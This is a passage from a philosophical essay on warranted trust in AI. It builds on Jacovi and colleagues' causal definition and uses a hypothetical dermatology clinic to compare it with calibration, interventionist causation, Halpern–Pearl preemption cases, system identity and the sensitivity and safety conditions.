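# Warranted trust in AI as trust caused by trustworthiness

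## Trust, trustworthiness and the question of warrant

People use artificial intelligence for work they cannot fully check, such as reading medical images or scoring loan applications, so they need a way to decide how far to trust it. Researchers have mostly asked whether people trust it too much or too little. The concept of warranted trust adds the question of where that trust comes from. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2021) defines a person's trust in an AI system as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it.

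In a hypothetical skin clinic, two doctors, Ruth and Tom, use the same program to sort photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious. It sorts 95% of them correctly. Ruth trusts it because she has read the results of its tests on patients like hers. Tom has never looked at the results, but the quick, uncluttered screen and the crisp coloured line drawn round each mole gave him the impression that the program must be right about 95% of the time. Both doctors rely on the program when they send patients home, and their patients do equally well. Something still seems wrong with Tom's trust, but it is hard to say what.

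The case is invented but plausible. Jacovi and colleagues use a similar example, and they cite work by Marzyeh Ghassemi and others on a clinical tool whose interface could raise doctors' confidence in it without significantly raising their accuracy.

### What Ruth and Tom have in common

Both doctors trust the program in a fairly exact sense. Jacovi and colleagues start from a simple account of trust between people, in which A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's interest and accepts being vulnerable to what B does. To trust a machine, in turn, is to believe that it will keep a certain contract and to accept being vulnerable to its actions. Vulnerability requires the trustor (the person who trusts) to see a bad outcome as possible but not certain. Ruth knows that a missed melanoma would be a disaster and that the program might miss one. If she had already diagnosed every mole herself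 and ran the program afterwards out of curiosity, nothing would depend on its answer, and she would not be trusting it, however highly she thought of it. For the same reason, Jacovi and colleagues dismiss experiments that ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. Reliance is imperfect evidence of trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it, and a person with too much to do may rely on a system simply to reduce their workload.

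The contract, which need not be a formal agreement, is the specific behaviour that the trustor counts on the system to deliver in a stated context. Jacovi and colleagues took the idea from philosophical work, chiefly Katherine Hawley's, that ties trust to commitments. They insist that any discussion of trust in AI should make the contract explicit, partly because people rarely trust a machine in every respect. They quote Robert Hoffman, a researcher on human–machine trust, who was sure that his word processor would handle simple documents well but crash on long ones. A contract can also concern something other than accuracy, such as privacy or equal treatment of different groups.

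Even a contract about accuracy needs to be specific. A classifier might choose between two answers and be right only half the time, no better than a coin toss. If its errors follow a pattern, and an explanation of how it works lets the user see which kinds of case it tends to get right, the user can sensibly trust it on those cases, even though its overall accuracy is unchanged. For Ruth and Tom, the contract is to tell suspicious moles from harmless ones, in photographs of the kind their clinic takes, about 95 times in 100. A program that fulfils that contract might break a similarly worded one at a clinic whose patients look different from those it was trained on.

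A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is able to keep it. People usually ask more of each other. A trustworthy person must be willing as well as competent, and psychologists often divide trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability applies easily to software, but *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) points out that integrity and benevolence are hard to apply to something that is not an agent. Jacovi and colleagues drop these two because they think the developers' intentions show up in what the system can do. That leaves open whether ability is enough, since a system might be able to keep a contract and still fail to keep it.

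Trust is a property of the person and trustworthiness is a property of the system, so either can be present without the other. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, give the human example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification and whose patients very probably trusted her. They also describe the reverse, in which prejudice leads people to withhold trust from someone who deserves it. Lee and See give examples of both problems with machines. They illustrate misuse, where people rely on automation they should not rely on, with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrate disuse, where people reject automation that would have helped them, with paper mills in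 which some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

### Three answers to one question

Since trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other, it is natural to want both. Tom trusts the program and the program is trustworthy, so whatever is wrong must lie in how the two are related. There are at least three accounts of how they ought to be related.

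One account holds that trust was sound if it was not betrayed. Jacovi and colleagues attribute this view to sociology and explain why it suits dealings between people. A person may be able and willing to keep a promise, then catch a cold and fail to keep it. It is hard to say whether that person was trustworthy, because trustworthiness requires both ability and intention, and bad luck can cause failure even when both are present. Sociologists therefore judge by the effect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes a related philosophical view, J. Adam Carter's proposal that trust succeeds only if the trustee does what was entrusted, as an archer's shot succeeds only if it hits the target. Carter, however, requires more than success for trust to be good.

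The relevant outcome has to be whether the contract was kept, not how well things went for the trustor. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe a hiker at a fork who consults an AI tool. It correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The path has no trees, and when a storm breaks, the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool did its job, so if the injury shows that anything was wrong, it was the hiker's choice of question.

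Even read this way, the outcome view has odd results at the clinic. On this view, Tom is not at fault on any day when the program reads his patients' moles correctly. Ruth is at fault on the day the program misses a melanoma in one of her patients, although she has read the evidence and the program is exactly as good as it was the day before. One could reply that the contract was only ever for 95 in 100, so a single miss does not break it. But that reply relies on the program's general capability, not on outcomes. Jacovi and colleagues set the view aside because, they say, an AI system has no real intentions to complicate matters and its capabilities are well defined. The second reason is fair for a mole classifier with a test record, but much less so for a general-purpose system whose uses nobody has listed.

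Lee and See give a second account, which compares the level of trust with the automation's capability. They call trust calibrated when the two correspond, overtrust when it exceeds capability and distrust when it falls short. Let *p* be the probability that the system keeps the contract and *q* the probability that the trustor assigns to its doing so. Trust is calibrated when *q* = *p*, too high when *q* > *p* and too low when *q* < *p*. This presupposes that *p* has a definite value, and Benk and Sokol object that in many real decisions nobody can say what a correct output would have been. At the clinic *p* does have a definite value, and Ruth and Tom both have *q* = *p* = 0.95. Both are therefore perfectly calibrated, so calibration does not distinguish Ruth's trust from Tom's.

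Lee and See's term "resolution", meaning how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, describes part of what is wrong with Tom's trust. If a series of programs had the same screen but ranged in accuracy from 60 to 95 per cent, Ruth, who goes by the test records, would trust each about as much as it deserved. Tom would trust them all at 95 per cent, which happens to match the accuracy of the program his clinic bought.

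Yet resolution requires only that trust and trustworthiness rise and fall together, and they may do so for more than one reason. Jacovi and colleagues observe that a company with a large budget can afford both a good model and a good interface. Where that is common, accurate models will tend to have polished interfaces. Tom's trust, which is based on polish, would then show respectable resolution across the products on the market, even though the models' accuracy did not cause it.

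On the third account, from Jacovi and colleagues, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Ruth's trust is warranted because it came from the test record, which the program's accuracy produced. Tom's trust came from the screen, so it is unwarranted, even though, as they say of such cases, it will not be betrayed.

The causal account is not simply calibration with an extra condition. Suppose a third doctor, Ines, reads the same test record as Ruth but discounts it out of habitual caution and expects the program to be right only 70 times in 100. The program's accuracy is what moved her, and a worse record would have moved her less. Her trust is warranted, and it is too low. The three accounts therefore cut across one another:

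| Case | Not betrayed | Level matches capability | Caused by trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, when the program reads a mole correctly | yes | yes | yes |
| Ruth, when the program misses a melanoma | no | yes | yes |
| Tom, when the program reads a mole correctly | yes | yes | no |
| Ines, when the program reads a mole correctly | yes | no | yes |

Much of the literature treats the last two columns as the same thing. Jacovi and colleagues encouraged this somewhat by remarking that warranted trust is sometimes called calibrated trust. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), a study of questionnaires, defines warranted trust as trust calibrated with trustworthiness, while Benk and Sokol instead use the causal condition to define "appropriate, calibrated or warranted" trust. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller use both meanings in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for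 Automated Systems* (2023). They first use "calibrated" and "warranted" interchangeably for trust that matches a system's true capabilities. Later they class trust that comes from a system's reputation or human-like appearance as unwarranted, because neither affects how reliable the system is. That judgement is about the source of the trust, and it would stand even if the level of trust were exactly right.

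Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) define these terms more carefully in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*. Of the 65 papers they reviewed, 16 used "calibrated trust", the most common term, and six used "warranted trust", with conflicting definitions. They call trust appropriate when it matches the system's trustworthiness, and warranted when that trustworthiness causes it. Trust can therefore be appropriate without being warranted, as in their example of a shopper who trusts a website somewhat because it looks well made. They expect warranted trust to be mostly appropriate too, which seems right as a rule of thumb, though Ines shows why it can't be a strict rule.

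### Other meanings of "warranted"

Philosophers use "warranted" more broadly, so readers who know their work could easily misread the causal definition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, "warranted" can mean justified, well-grounded or plausible. Trust is justified if it is rational, for instance because good evidence supports it. It is well-grounded if the one trusted is trustworthy. It is plausible if the conditions for trust exist, which they do not between people who feel only antagonism for each other. The trust of Alemi's patients may well have been justified, since they had the usual signs that someone is a doctor, but it was not well-grounded.

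Tom's trust is well-grounded. Whether it is justified depends on whether a polished screen counts as evidence of accuracy, and it may be some evidence where large budgets buy both. Neither "well-grounded" nor "justified" captures the objection to his trust. Causal warrant implies well-grounded trust, because trustworthiness must exist to cause anything, but Tom's case shows that the converse fails. The closest philosophical relative is the externalist view of justification, on which the reasons that make trust rational can lie in what caused it, whether or not the trustor is aware of them. However, externalists usually ask whether that cause is a reliable guide in general, while Jacovi and colleagues ask whether this particular system's trustworthiness produced this particular trust.

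### Trust or mere reliance

Philosophers also dispute whether anyone can trust a program. Many follow Annette Baier in holding that trust can be betrayed, whereas reliance on a shelf or an alarm clock can only be disappointed. Some conclude that people can only rely on software, because it has no goodwill and makes no commitments. Others defend notions of trust that fit software, and Jacovi and colleagues speak of trust because users treat AI systems as if they had intentions. The question of cause arises either way, since even if Tom merely relies on the program, he does so because of its screen.

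## The causal definition and its manipulation test

The claim that Tom relies on the program because of its screen is causal, and Jacovi and colleagues offer a test for such claims. Let H be a person, M an AI model and C a contract. H's trust in M is warranted if M's trustworthiness causes it. That holds if it is "theoretically possible to manipulate M's capability to maintain C" in such a way that H's trust in M changes. If no such manipulation would change the trust, it is unwarranted, however accurate it may be. Similarly, distrust is warranted if M's inability to maintain C causes it.

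### What it means to intervene

The definition borrows from interventionist theories of causation, which start from the idea that if one thing causes another, changing the first in the right way will change the second. James Woodward's *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a barometer. Low air pressure lowers the reading and also brings a storm, so people can predict storms by watching the barometer, but they can't cause one by pushing the needle down.

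The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a barometer reading from setting it. P(storm | reading = low) is the chance of a storm when someone observes a low reading, and it is high. P(storm | do(reading = low)) is the chance of a storm when someone sets the reading to low, and it is the same as on any other day.

In Pearl's method, each variable has an equation that lists its direct causes. The barometer reading and the storm both depend on the pressure. Intervening on the reading means deleting its equation, setting the reading to a chosen value, and leaving every other equation alone. On a diagram, this means erasing the arrows that point to the reading. The reading does not appear in the equation for the storm, so the chance of a storm does not change. The size of a causal effect is the value the effect takes when the cause is set to one level,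 minus its value when the cause is set to another, with the background the same both times.

Not every deliberate change counts as an intervention. An experimenter who checks the air pressure and then sets a barometer's needle to match will find that low readings still coincide with storms. A doctor who hands out a useless drug may see patients improve because they expect to. Woodward therefore sets four conditions. The intervention alone must fix the value of the cause. It must not influence the effect by a route that bypasses the cause, as handing out the drug does. It must not come from something that influences the effect by another route. It must leave the effect's other causes unchanged.

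Suppose a technician at the skin clinic wants to know whether the program's accuracy affects the doctors' trust, and makes the program worse by retraining it on fewer photographs. If the technician also sends out a notice about the downgrade, the doctors may react to the notice, which violates the second condition. If a budget cut both prompted the retraining and made the doctors suspicious, that violates the third. Redesigning the screen the same afternoon violates the fourth.

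The definition includes the word "theoretically" because the causal claim can be true even if nobody carries out the intervention. The moon's gravity causes the tides, although there may be no physical way to change its pull without also disturbing the tides by some other route. Woodward argues that we can still use Newton's theory to work out what would happen to the tides if only the pull were different. Similarly, Ruth's trust can be warranted even if no one at the clinic has the skill or permission to retrain anything.

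Critics object that this is circular, because to intervene is already to cause something. Woodward accepts that the theory does not reduce causation to anything non-causal, but denies that this makes it empty. The technician needs to know some causal facts about the retraining, such as that it did not alter the screen, but does not need to know beforehand whether accuracy affects trust.

### The interface example in numbers

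The budget example that Jacovi and colleagues use to explain unwarranted trust has the same structure as the barometer. Budget takes the place of air pressure, and accuracy and interface quality take the places of the storm and the reading. For Ruth and Tom the arrows run like this:

budget → accuracy → test record → Ruth's trust

budget → interface → Tom's trust

We can make the difference exact with invented numbers. Let *B* be the budget and *G* the polish of the interface, each on a scale from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). As before, *p* is the program's chance of being right and *q* is a doctor's estimate of that chance.

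*p* = 0.60 + 0.35*B*

*G* = *B*

*q*(Ruth) = *p*

*q*(Tom) = 0.60 + 0.35*G*

| Situation | Accuracy | Interface | Ruth's trust | Tom's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's program (*B* = 1) | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A cheaper product (*B* = 0.4) | 0.74 | 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| The clinic's program, accuracy set to 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| The clinic's program, interface set to 0 | 0.95 | 0.0 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

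The first two rows describe products as the developers sell them, and on those Tom is as well calibrated as Ruth. They respond differently to the interventions in the last two rows. Ruth's trust falls by 25 points when the accuracy is set to 0.70, and Tom's falls by 35 points when the interface is stripped down. Neither intervention changes the other person's trust.

Ruth's equation doesn't show the delay between a change in accuracy and a change in her trust. She learns about accuracy from the test record, so the technician has to make the program worse before anyone tests it. If someone swapped in a worse model tonight, Ruth would still have the same 95% in mind tomorrow. Lee and See use the term "temporal specificity" for how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment, and Ruth's is low. Unless the manipulation test allows time for evidence to reach the trustor,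 it puts her in the same class as Tom.

Jacovi and colleagues accept that the program will not betray Tom's trust while nothing changes. They object that his correct predictions of what the program will do depend on the quality of the interface, which in other situations may be missing or may no longer correlate with accuracy.

Suppose a start-up spends nearly its whole budget on design and sells a program with a perfect screen and an accuracy of 0.70. Tom trusts it at 0.95, so in 1,000 moles he expects 50 errors and gets 300. A university group then offers a program with an accuracy of 0.95 and a screen that scores 0.2. Tom trusts that one at 0.67 and probably doesn't use it.

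Tom's trust could lead to harm even if he retires before the clinic changes supplier. An update could make the program he already has less accurate without changing its screen, and his confidence would stay the same. Jacovi and colleagues also make an ethical claim, that trust in AI is desirable only if it is warranted. They concede that unwarranted trust may benefit some parties, and the start-up with the good designer is an obvious candidate.

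### How trustworthiness reaches the trustor

A doctor cannot see a system's accuracy directly, so she has to judge it indirectly. Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of trust. One, which they call extrinsic, is the system's behaviour, much as a patient trusts a physician with a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence may be an expert's opinion, results from actual use or performance on a test set. They describe extrinsic trust as, in essence, trust in the evaluation, which must itself be trustworthy. Ideally, only a system able to keep the contract could pass the evaluation, but it is often hard to know whether a test record meets that standard.

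Intrinsic trust comes from the system's reasoning. The user has to understand how the system actually reaches its answers, and that reasoning has to match what the user already believes about good reasoning in the field. Someone who thinks the number of commas in a text is irrelevant to its meaning has more reason to trust a text classifier after learning that it ignores commas. A dermatologist might be reassured that the mole program uses the mole's border and colour and ignores the ruler beside it. A layperson with no views on moles gains no intrinsic trust from the same explanation, even if the model is a small decision tree that anyone could follow.

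The intrinsic route creates a difficulty that Jacovi and colleagues do not discuss. In their account of extrinsic trust, a trustworthy model causes good test results, which cause the trust. In their account of intrinsic trust, sound reasoning both makes the model trustworthy and causes the user to trust it. Reasoning is then a common cause of capability and trust, just as air pressure is a common cause of a storm and a barometer reading. If a fault in the last line of code swapped the two labels in one case out of four, the reasoning would be as good as ever but the program's answers would be much worse, and a dermatologist who looked only at the reasoning would still trust the program. Taken literally, her trust is unwarranted under the test, which cannot be what Jacovi and colleagues intend.

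The natural repair is to count the reasoning as part of the capability, so that manipulating the reasoning also manipulates the capability. This is realistic for most changes, because a classifier that gets worse has usually begun to weigh the evidence differently. Tom's trust still fails the test, since the colour of the outline round a mole plays no part in how the program classifies it.

Confidence in the developer belongs to neither route. Jacovi and colleagues treat it as indirect trust between people, and consider the question of whether it is warranted ill-defined. This excludes many cases, since the maker's name may be all that a user knows about a product.

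### Warranted but too high, unwarranted but exact

*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (2025), which proposes a way to rate AI systems so that users know how far to trust them, cites Jacovi and colleagues for the principle that a user should trust a model as much as it deserves, but not more. This principle about the level of trust does not follow from the causal definition, because warranted trust can still be too high or too low. Ines's trust, for example, is warranted but too low, because she reads the test record but discounts it.

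Suppose that Leila, another doctor, reads every test record and always adds 15 points out of optimism, so that *q* = *p* + 0.15. If the technician sets a program's accuracy to 80%, 70% and 60% in turn, and has it tested each time, her trust goes from 95% to 85% to 75%. It follows accuracy point for point, and it is wrong every time. (Her rule can hold only for accuracies below 85%. At 85% she would be certain of the program and see no risk in it, so she would no longer be trusting it.)

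Suppose the clinic had instead bought a slightly cheaper product that is right 90% of the time and whose screen makes Tom 90% confident in it. If its accuracy were changed to 80%, 70% or 60%, Tom's trust would stay at 90%. His trust matches the program's accuracy as sold, but would be wrong at any other setting.

In the short run, Leila may do more harm than Tom. A clinic might let doctors send a patient home based on the program's result only if that result is at least 90% likely to be right. Leila will do so with a program that is 75% accurate, accepting 25 errors in every 100 moles when the rule allows ten. Tom, with his 90% program, meets the rule exactly. However, a colleague who knows Leila can correct her estimate by subtracting 15 percentage points. No fixed correction would work for Tom, because the error in his trust changes whenever the program's accuracy changes but the screen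 does not.

### Direction, size and range

The definition requires only that some manipulation of capability would change the trust. It follows interventionism, which, as Woodward's encyclopedia entry explains, requires only that some intervention on the cause goes with some change in the effect. This weak condition is useful for many scientific purposes because it picks out anything that makes a difference at all, but as a condition for good trust, it counts too many cases of trust as good.

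Under the causal definition, trust can be warranted even if trustworthiness barely affects it. For example, a doctor whose trust in a program rises from 94.85% to 95% as its accuracy rises from 80% to 95% has warranted trust, although in practice she ignores how good the program is.

Trust can also pass the manipulation test when it falls as trustworthiness rises. Suppose a better program catches more melanomas that look harmless to the eye. Marek, who trusts his eye, takes these for false alarms, so as accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, his trust falls from 90% to 75%. Manipulating the program's capability would show that it affects his trust. The second half of the definition does not exclude him, because it does not mention direction. One could reply that the first half does, since it is odd to say that trustworthiness causes trust that it reduces, but the second half is supposed to explain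 what the first half means.

Extreme handicaps cause the most trouble for the definition, because they make even Tom's trust count as warranted. Suppose that one mole in ten is suspicious and that the technician makes the program call every mole suspicious. Its accuracy drops to 10%, and Tom notices within a morning. This manipulation of the program's capability changes his trust, so by the letter of the definition his trust was warranted all along. Hardly anyone would keep trusting the program after such a change. When Jacovi and colleagues say that manipulating a model's predictions will not affect interface-based trust, they describe someone who never looks at the predictions.

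Their advice on evaluation is more demanding than the definition. They propose that how much trust changes after a manipulation indicates the level of warranted trust. This deals with the tiny changes, but a doctor who panics and loses 45 points of trust when accuracy falls by 15 would score three times as high as Ruth.

A better way to state warrant is as a dependence with a direction, a size and a range. Let *q*(*a*) be the trust a person would have if someone set the system's accuracy to *a*, left the interface and everything else alone, and gave the evidence time to arrive. Between two accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, the dependence is

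*s* = [*q*(*a*₂) − *q*(*a*₁)] / (*a*₂ − *a*₁),

the number of points by which trust changes for each point of accuracy.

| Trustor | Trust at 80% accuracy | Trust at 95% accuracy | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80% | 95% | 1 |
| Tom | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| The barely moved doctor | 94.85% | 95% | 0.01 |
| Marek | 90% | 75% | −1 |
| The doctor who panics | 50% | 95% | 3 |

Trust is then warranted over a range of capability to the extent that *s* is positive and near 1 throughout that range. The condition must hold throughout because *s* can average 1 even if trust stays flat over most of the range and then drops suddenly. If Tom's trust stays at 95% until the program's accuracy is absurdly low and then falls to 10%, his average *s* between 10% and 95% accuracy is exactly 1, the same as Ruth's. Between 80% and 95%, where a mole program might end up after an update or a change of camera, it is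 0. Anyone who calls trust warranted should therefore state the range, which should cover the levels of capability the system could plausibly have.

The measure is close to Lee and See's resolution, except that *s* concerns only cases where someone changes capability and nothing else. Tom can therefore score 0 even though his resolution across the products on the market is perfect. A high score does not imply good calibration, since Leila scores 1 wherever her rule applies.

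A score of zero can also result from two effects that cancel. Suppose a doctor reads the test record as Ruth does, but is as put off by unexpected alarms as Marek is. Higher accuracy raises her trust through the record and lowers it equally through the alarms. Woodward distinguishes a total cause, which changes the effect when all the routes are open, from a direct cause, which changes it when the variables on the other routes are held fixed. If the technician kept the number of surprising alarms constant, this doctor's trust would rise with accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues do not say which kind of cause they mean. The total effect, which is zero here, matters for deciding whether to rely on her trust, but knowing that she reads the record properly helps a great deal in deciding what to teach her. A doctor who would trust the system because of either the record or the screen alone raises a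 different problem, which affects counterfactual definitions generally.

### How much can change before it is another system?

Extreme manipulations raise a further difficulty, because a system that is changed enough may become a different system. Jacovi and colleagues propose experiments in which the researcher handicaps the model, improves its predictions or even replaces it with an oracle, a source of answers that is always right. But the definition is about H's trust in M. If H's trust changes after the researcher replaces M with an oracle, the researcher may not have manipulated M's capability, but only given H something else to trust.

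Interventionists have discussed this problem before. Woodward observes that changing the value of a variable seems to require that the same thing could have either value. A particle, for example, can be in one place or another. But if the variable is "animal" and its values are raven, kitten and lizard, nobody has a clear idea of what it would be to turn a raven into a kitten. Some theorists conclude that being a raven is not a cause of being black, and that a proper causal claim would name the genes and biochemical pathways that produce the pigment.

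Whether an AI system's trustworthiness is more like a particle's position or more like being a raven depends on what makes it the same system over time. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argues that a system remains the same only if it keeps three things: its technical function, such as predicting credit risk from financial data; its trustworthiness profile, which is the set of contracts it has to keep; and its level of trustworthiness. In a toy example, the only contract is to maintain accuracy above 90%. The level is 1 if accuracy is 90% or more, 0.5 if it is at least 70% but less than 90%, and 0 if it is below 70%.

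By that scale, a mole program remains the same program if it falls from 95% to 91%, but not if it falls to 85%. The system's physical and logical make-up matters much less. Two parcel-sorting machines with different deep-learning models are identical as sorting machines as long as their levels match. Two copies of one fracture-detection tool stop being identical when one hospital retrains its copy carefully and the other does not. If an exercise app declines because of a bug and regains its old level only after engineers replace the model, it has not persisted, so the company may be right to market it as new.

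Ferrario takes the notion of a contract from Jacovi and colleagues, but the two accounts do not fit together. By Ferrario's measure, a system's trustworthiness stays the same while its accuracy varies within one level. Its trustworthiness changes only when it crosses into another level, and it is then no longer the same system. So nobody could change the trustworthiness of the same system, and if warrant requires that possibility, no one's trust in any AI system is warranted, including Ruth's. Ferrario does not draw this conclusion, which follows only from combining the two theories.

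One solution is to drop the requirement that the change be possible for the same system. In what Woodward calls a "setting" intervention, one writes a new value into the equation without asking how the change could come about. One can then set *p* to 0.70 in Ruth's equation without asking whether the system would still be the same one. However, this permissive notion also makes being a kitten a cause of warm blood, which some philosophers accept and others do not. The word "theoretically" in the definition is compatible with either view.

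One could also reject Ferrario's criterion for this purpose. Ferrario wants to help regulators and hospitals decide whether a device that keeps changing is still the one they approved, and a strict rule about performance suits that job. People who trust software seem to follow a looser rule. Robert Hoffman, whose word processor crashed on long documents, also remarked that his trust in many of its functions became tentative after every upgrade. That makes sense if he thought of the word processor as the same program, with abilities that might have changed.

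A third possibility is that the object of trust is a role. On this view, Ruth trusts whatever responds when she uploads a photograph at her clinic. The role stays the same when the model changes, so even an oracle could fill it, as long as the screen and the contract stay the same. This fits the experiments that Jacovi and colleagues have in mind, though strictly speaking it replaces trust in M with trust in whatever takes M's place.

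Limiting the range makes the choice less pressing. To find out how trust behaves between 80% and 95% accuracy, the technician only has to retrain the program on fewer or more photographs, and most people would say it remains the same program. The oracle calls for more caution because it lies far outside that range, and because a doctor whose confidence followed accuracy all the way to 100% would, like Leila at 85%, no longer be trusting the answers.

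## Counterfactual definitions: sensitivity and safety

The manipulation test gives the wrong result when a program's accuracy led a doctor to trust it, but she would trust it for another reason if the accuracy were removed. Hana, who works at the same clinic as Ruth and Tom, trusts any diagnostic program that has a good test record or a famous maker. The mole program has both. She read the record, thought it good enough, and never found out who the maker was. If the technician ruined the program and new tests exposed the damage, Hana would look up the maker and go on trusting the program. Her trust is therefore unwarranted by the test, even though the good record caused it.

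Her colleagues Piet and Vera apply the same rule. Piet trusted the program because he recognised the maker's name, and he never opened the record. Vera read a leaflet that gave both the name and the record, and either would have been enough for her. Both would also keep trusting the program if it were ruined. The test therefore gives the same result for all three doctors, even though the program's accuracy led Hana to trust it and had no influence on Piet.

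Jacovi and colleagues might set these cases aside, because they leave trust that rests on the developer to future work. But the same difficulty arises when trust doesn't rest on the developer, as with a doctor who would accept either a good record or a polished screen.

### Causes with a backup

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes general causal claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, from claims about what caused a particular event, such as one man's cancer last year. Hana's trust is a particular event. Lawyers often apply the "but-for" test to such events, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Halpern shows the test's weakness with a well-known example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered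 the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the test, yet we still want to call it the cause.

This pattern is known in the literature as preemption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes it as a case in which two routes could each have produced the outcome, but only one operates. In overdetermination, both operate. Hana's reading of the record preempted the maker's name, Piet's recognition of the name preempted the record, and Vera's trust is overdetermined.

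The philosopher David Lewis tried to repair the but-for test by counting one event as a cause of another if a chain of events links them, each depending on the one before. This can work for Hana. Suppose she read the record at nine and decided then not to bother with the maker. If her memory of the good record had vanished at ten, she would have had nothing else to go on. So her trust depends on the memory, and the memory depends on the record. But the repair fails when the backup is still under way when the effect occurs. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) discusses two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns it down, and fire B would have done so soon afterwards, so the loss of the house does not depend on fire A, either directly or through a chain.

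Halpern and Pearl instead ask whether the effect depends on the cause when we hold certain other facts fixed. Halpern's 2015 version sets three conditions. First, the cause and the effect must both have happened. Second, there must be some set of other facts such that, if the cause had been different and those facts had stayed the same, the effect would not have happened. In Suzy's case, the fact we hold fixed is that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. Third, the cause must contain nothing superfluous. Otherwise, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

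Hana's case works the same way. Let *A* = 1 if the program is accurate, *R* = 1 if its record is good, *F* = 1 if its maker is famous, *L* = 1 if Hana looks up the maker, and *T* = 1 if she trusts the program. Each is 0 otherwise.

*R* = *A*

*L* = 1 − *R*

*T* = 1 if *R* = 1, or if *L* = 1 and *F* = 1

If we set *A* to 0 and let everything else follow, *R* becomes 0, *L* becomes 1 and *T* stays at 1. But Hana never looked up the maker, so *L* was actually 0. If we keep *L* at 0 while setting *A* to 0, *T* falls to 0, so the program's accuracy caused her trust.

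In Piet's case, no fact we could hold fixed would give this result, because the maker's fame is enough for his trust whatever the accuracy. We could get it by imagining an unknown maker, since Piet would then have opened the record. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) warns against a similar move in a story about an assassin who poisons a drink while a backup stands by. If the first assassin had held off, the victim's death would have depended on the backup, but the backup is still not a cause of it. Halpern's definition blocks the move by requiring the other facts to stay as they were.

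Vera's case is harder to classify. Her trust disappears only if we change both the accuracy and the maker's fame, so under Halpern's definition the accuracy is only part of a cause. Under the earlier definitions by Halpern and Pearl, which allow some changes to other facts, the accuracy is a cause in its own right.

| Doctor | What happened | Trust if the program becomes inaccurate | Role of accuracy (Halpern's 2015 definition) |
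|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | read the record and stopped there | continues | a cause |
| Piet | recognised the maker and stopped there | continues | not a cause |
| Vera | read both together | continues | part of a cause |

### What stays fixed

Jacovi and colleagues do not say what happens to the backup when someone changes the program's capability. If the backup is allowed to operate, none of the three doctors has warranted trust. If we may hold facts fixed, Hana has it. If we may also suppose that the maker is unknown, all three have it, even Piet, because each doctor's trust would then depend on the program's accuracy.

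Woodward requires an intervention to leave the effect's other causes alone, which excludes the unknown maker. This requirement does not settle whether Hana's search for the maker may go ahead, because the bad record would itself cause that search.

The answer also depends on which variables we include. If we leave out *L*, Hana's equations become the same as Vera's. Halpern and Pearl welcome this dependence because it turns the dispute into one about which model describes the case better. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues that we may treat a possible cause as preempted only if independent evidence supports this, and that the two main definitions in the Halpern–Pearl tradition break that rule. For Hana, such evidence might be a browser history that includes the test record but no search for the maker.

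All this concerns how a doctor came to trust the program. The clinic's manager may care more about whether the doctors would notice if the program got worse. Hana would be no better than Piet at noticing, whatever caused her trust. Two conditions from the theory of knowledge, sensitivity and safety, address the manager's question more directly.

### Sensitivity and safety

A belief can be true by accident, and one condition philosophers have proposed to rule this out is sensitivity. A person's belief is sensitive if they would not hold it if it were false. For example, my belief that there is a tree in my garden is sensitive because I would not hold it if nobody had planted one. Becker and Black trace the condition to Fred Dretske (1971) and Alvin Goldman (1976), though most people associate it with Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981).

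Philosophers explain this using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The more a world resembles the actual world, the nearer it is. Sensitivity concerns the nearest worlds in which the belief is false. My belief about the tree can be sensitive even though I would be wrong if I were a brain in a vat, because a world in which I am one is much further away than a world in which my garden has no tree.

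The main rival to sensitivity is safety. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have held it and been wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares three versions. Ernest Sosa's requires that the belief would be true if the person held it. Timothy Williamson's requires that the person avoid error in every similar case. Duncan Pritchard's is more lenient, requiring the belief to be true in all very close possible worlds but only in most other nearby ones.

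Both conditions also apply to trust. Let *A* again mean that the system can keep the contract, and *T* that the trustor trusts it to do so. The notation *P* □→ *Q* means "if *P* were true, *Q* would be true".

Sensitivity: not *A* □→ not *T*. In the nearest worlds where the system cannot keep the contract, the trustor does not trust it.

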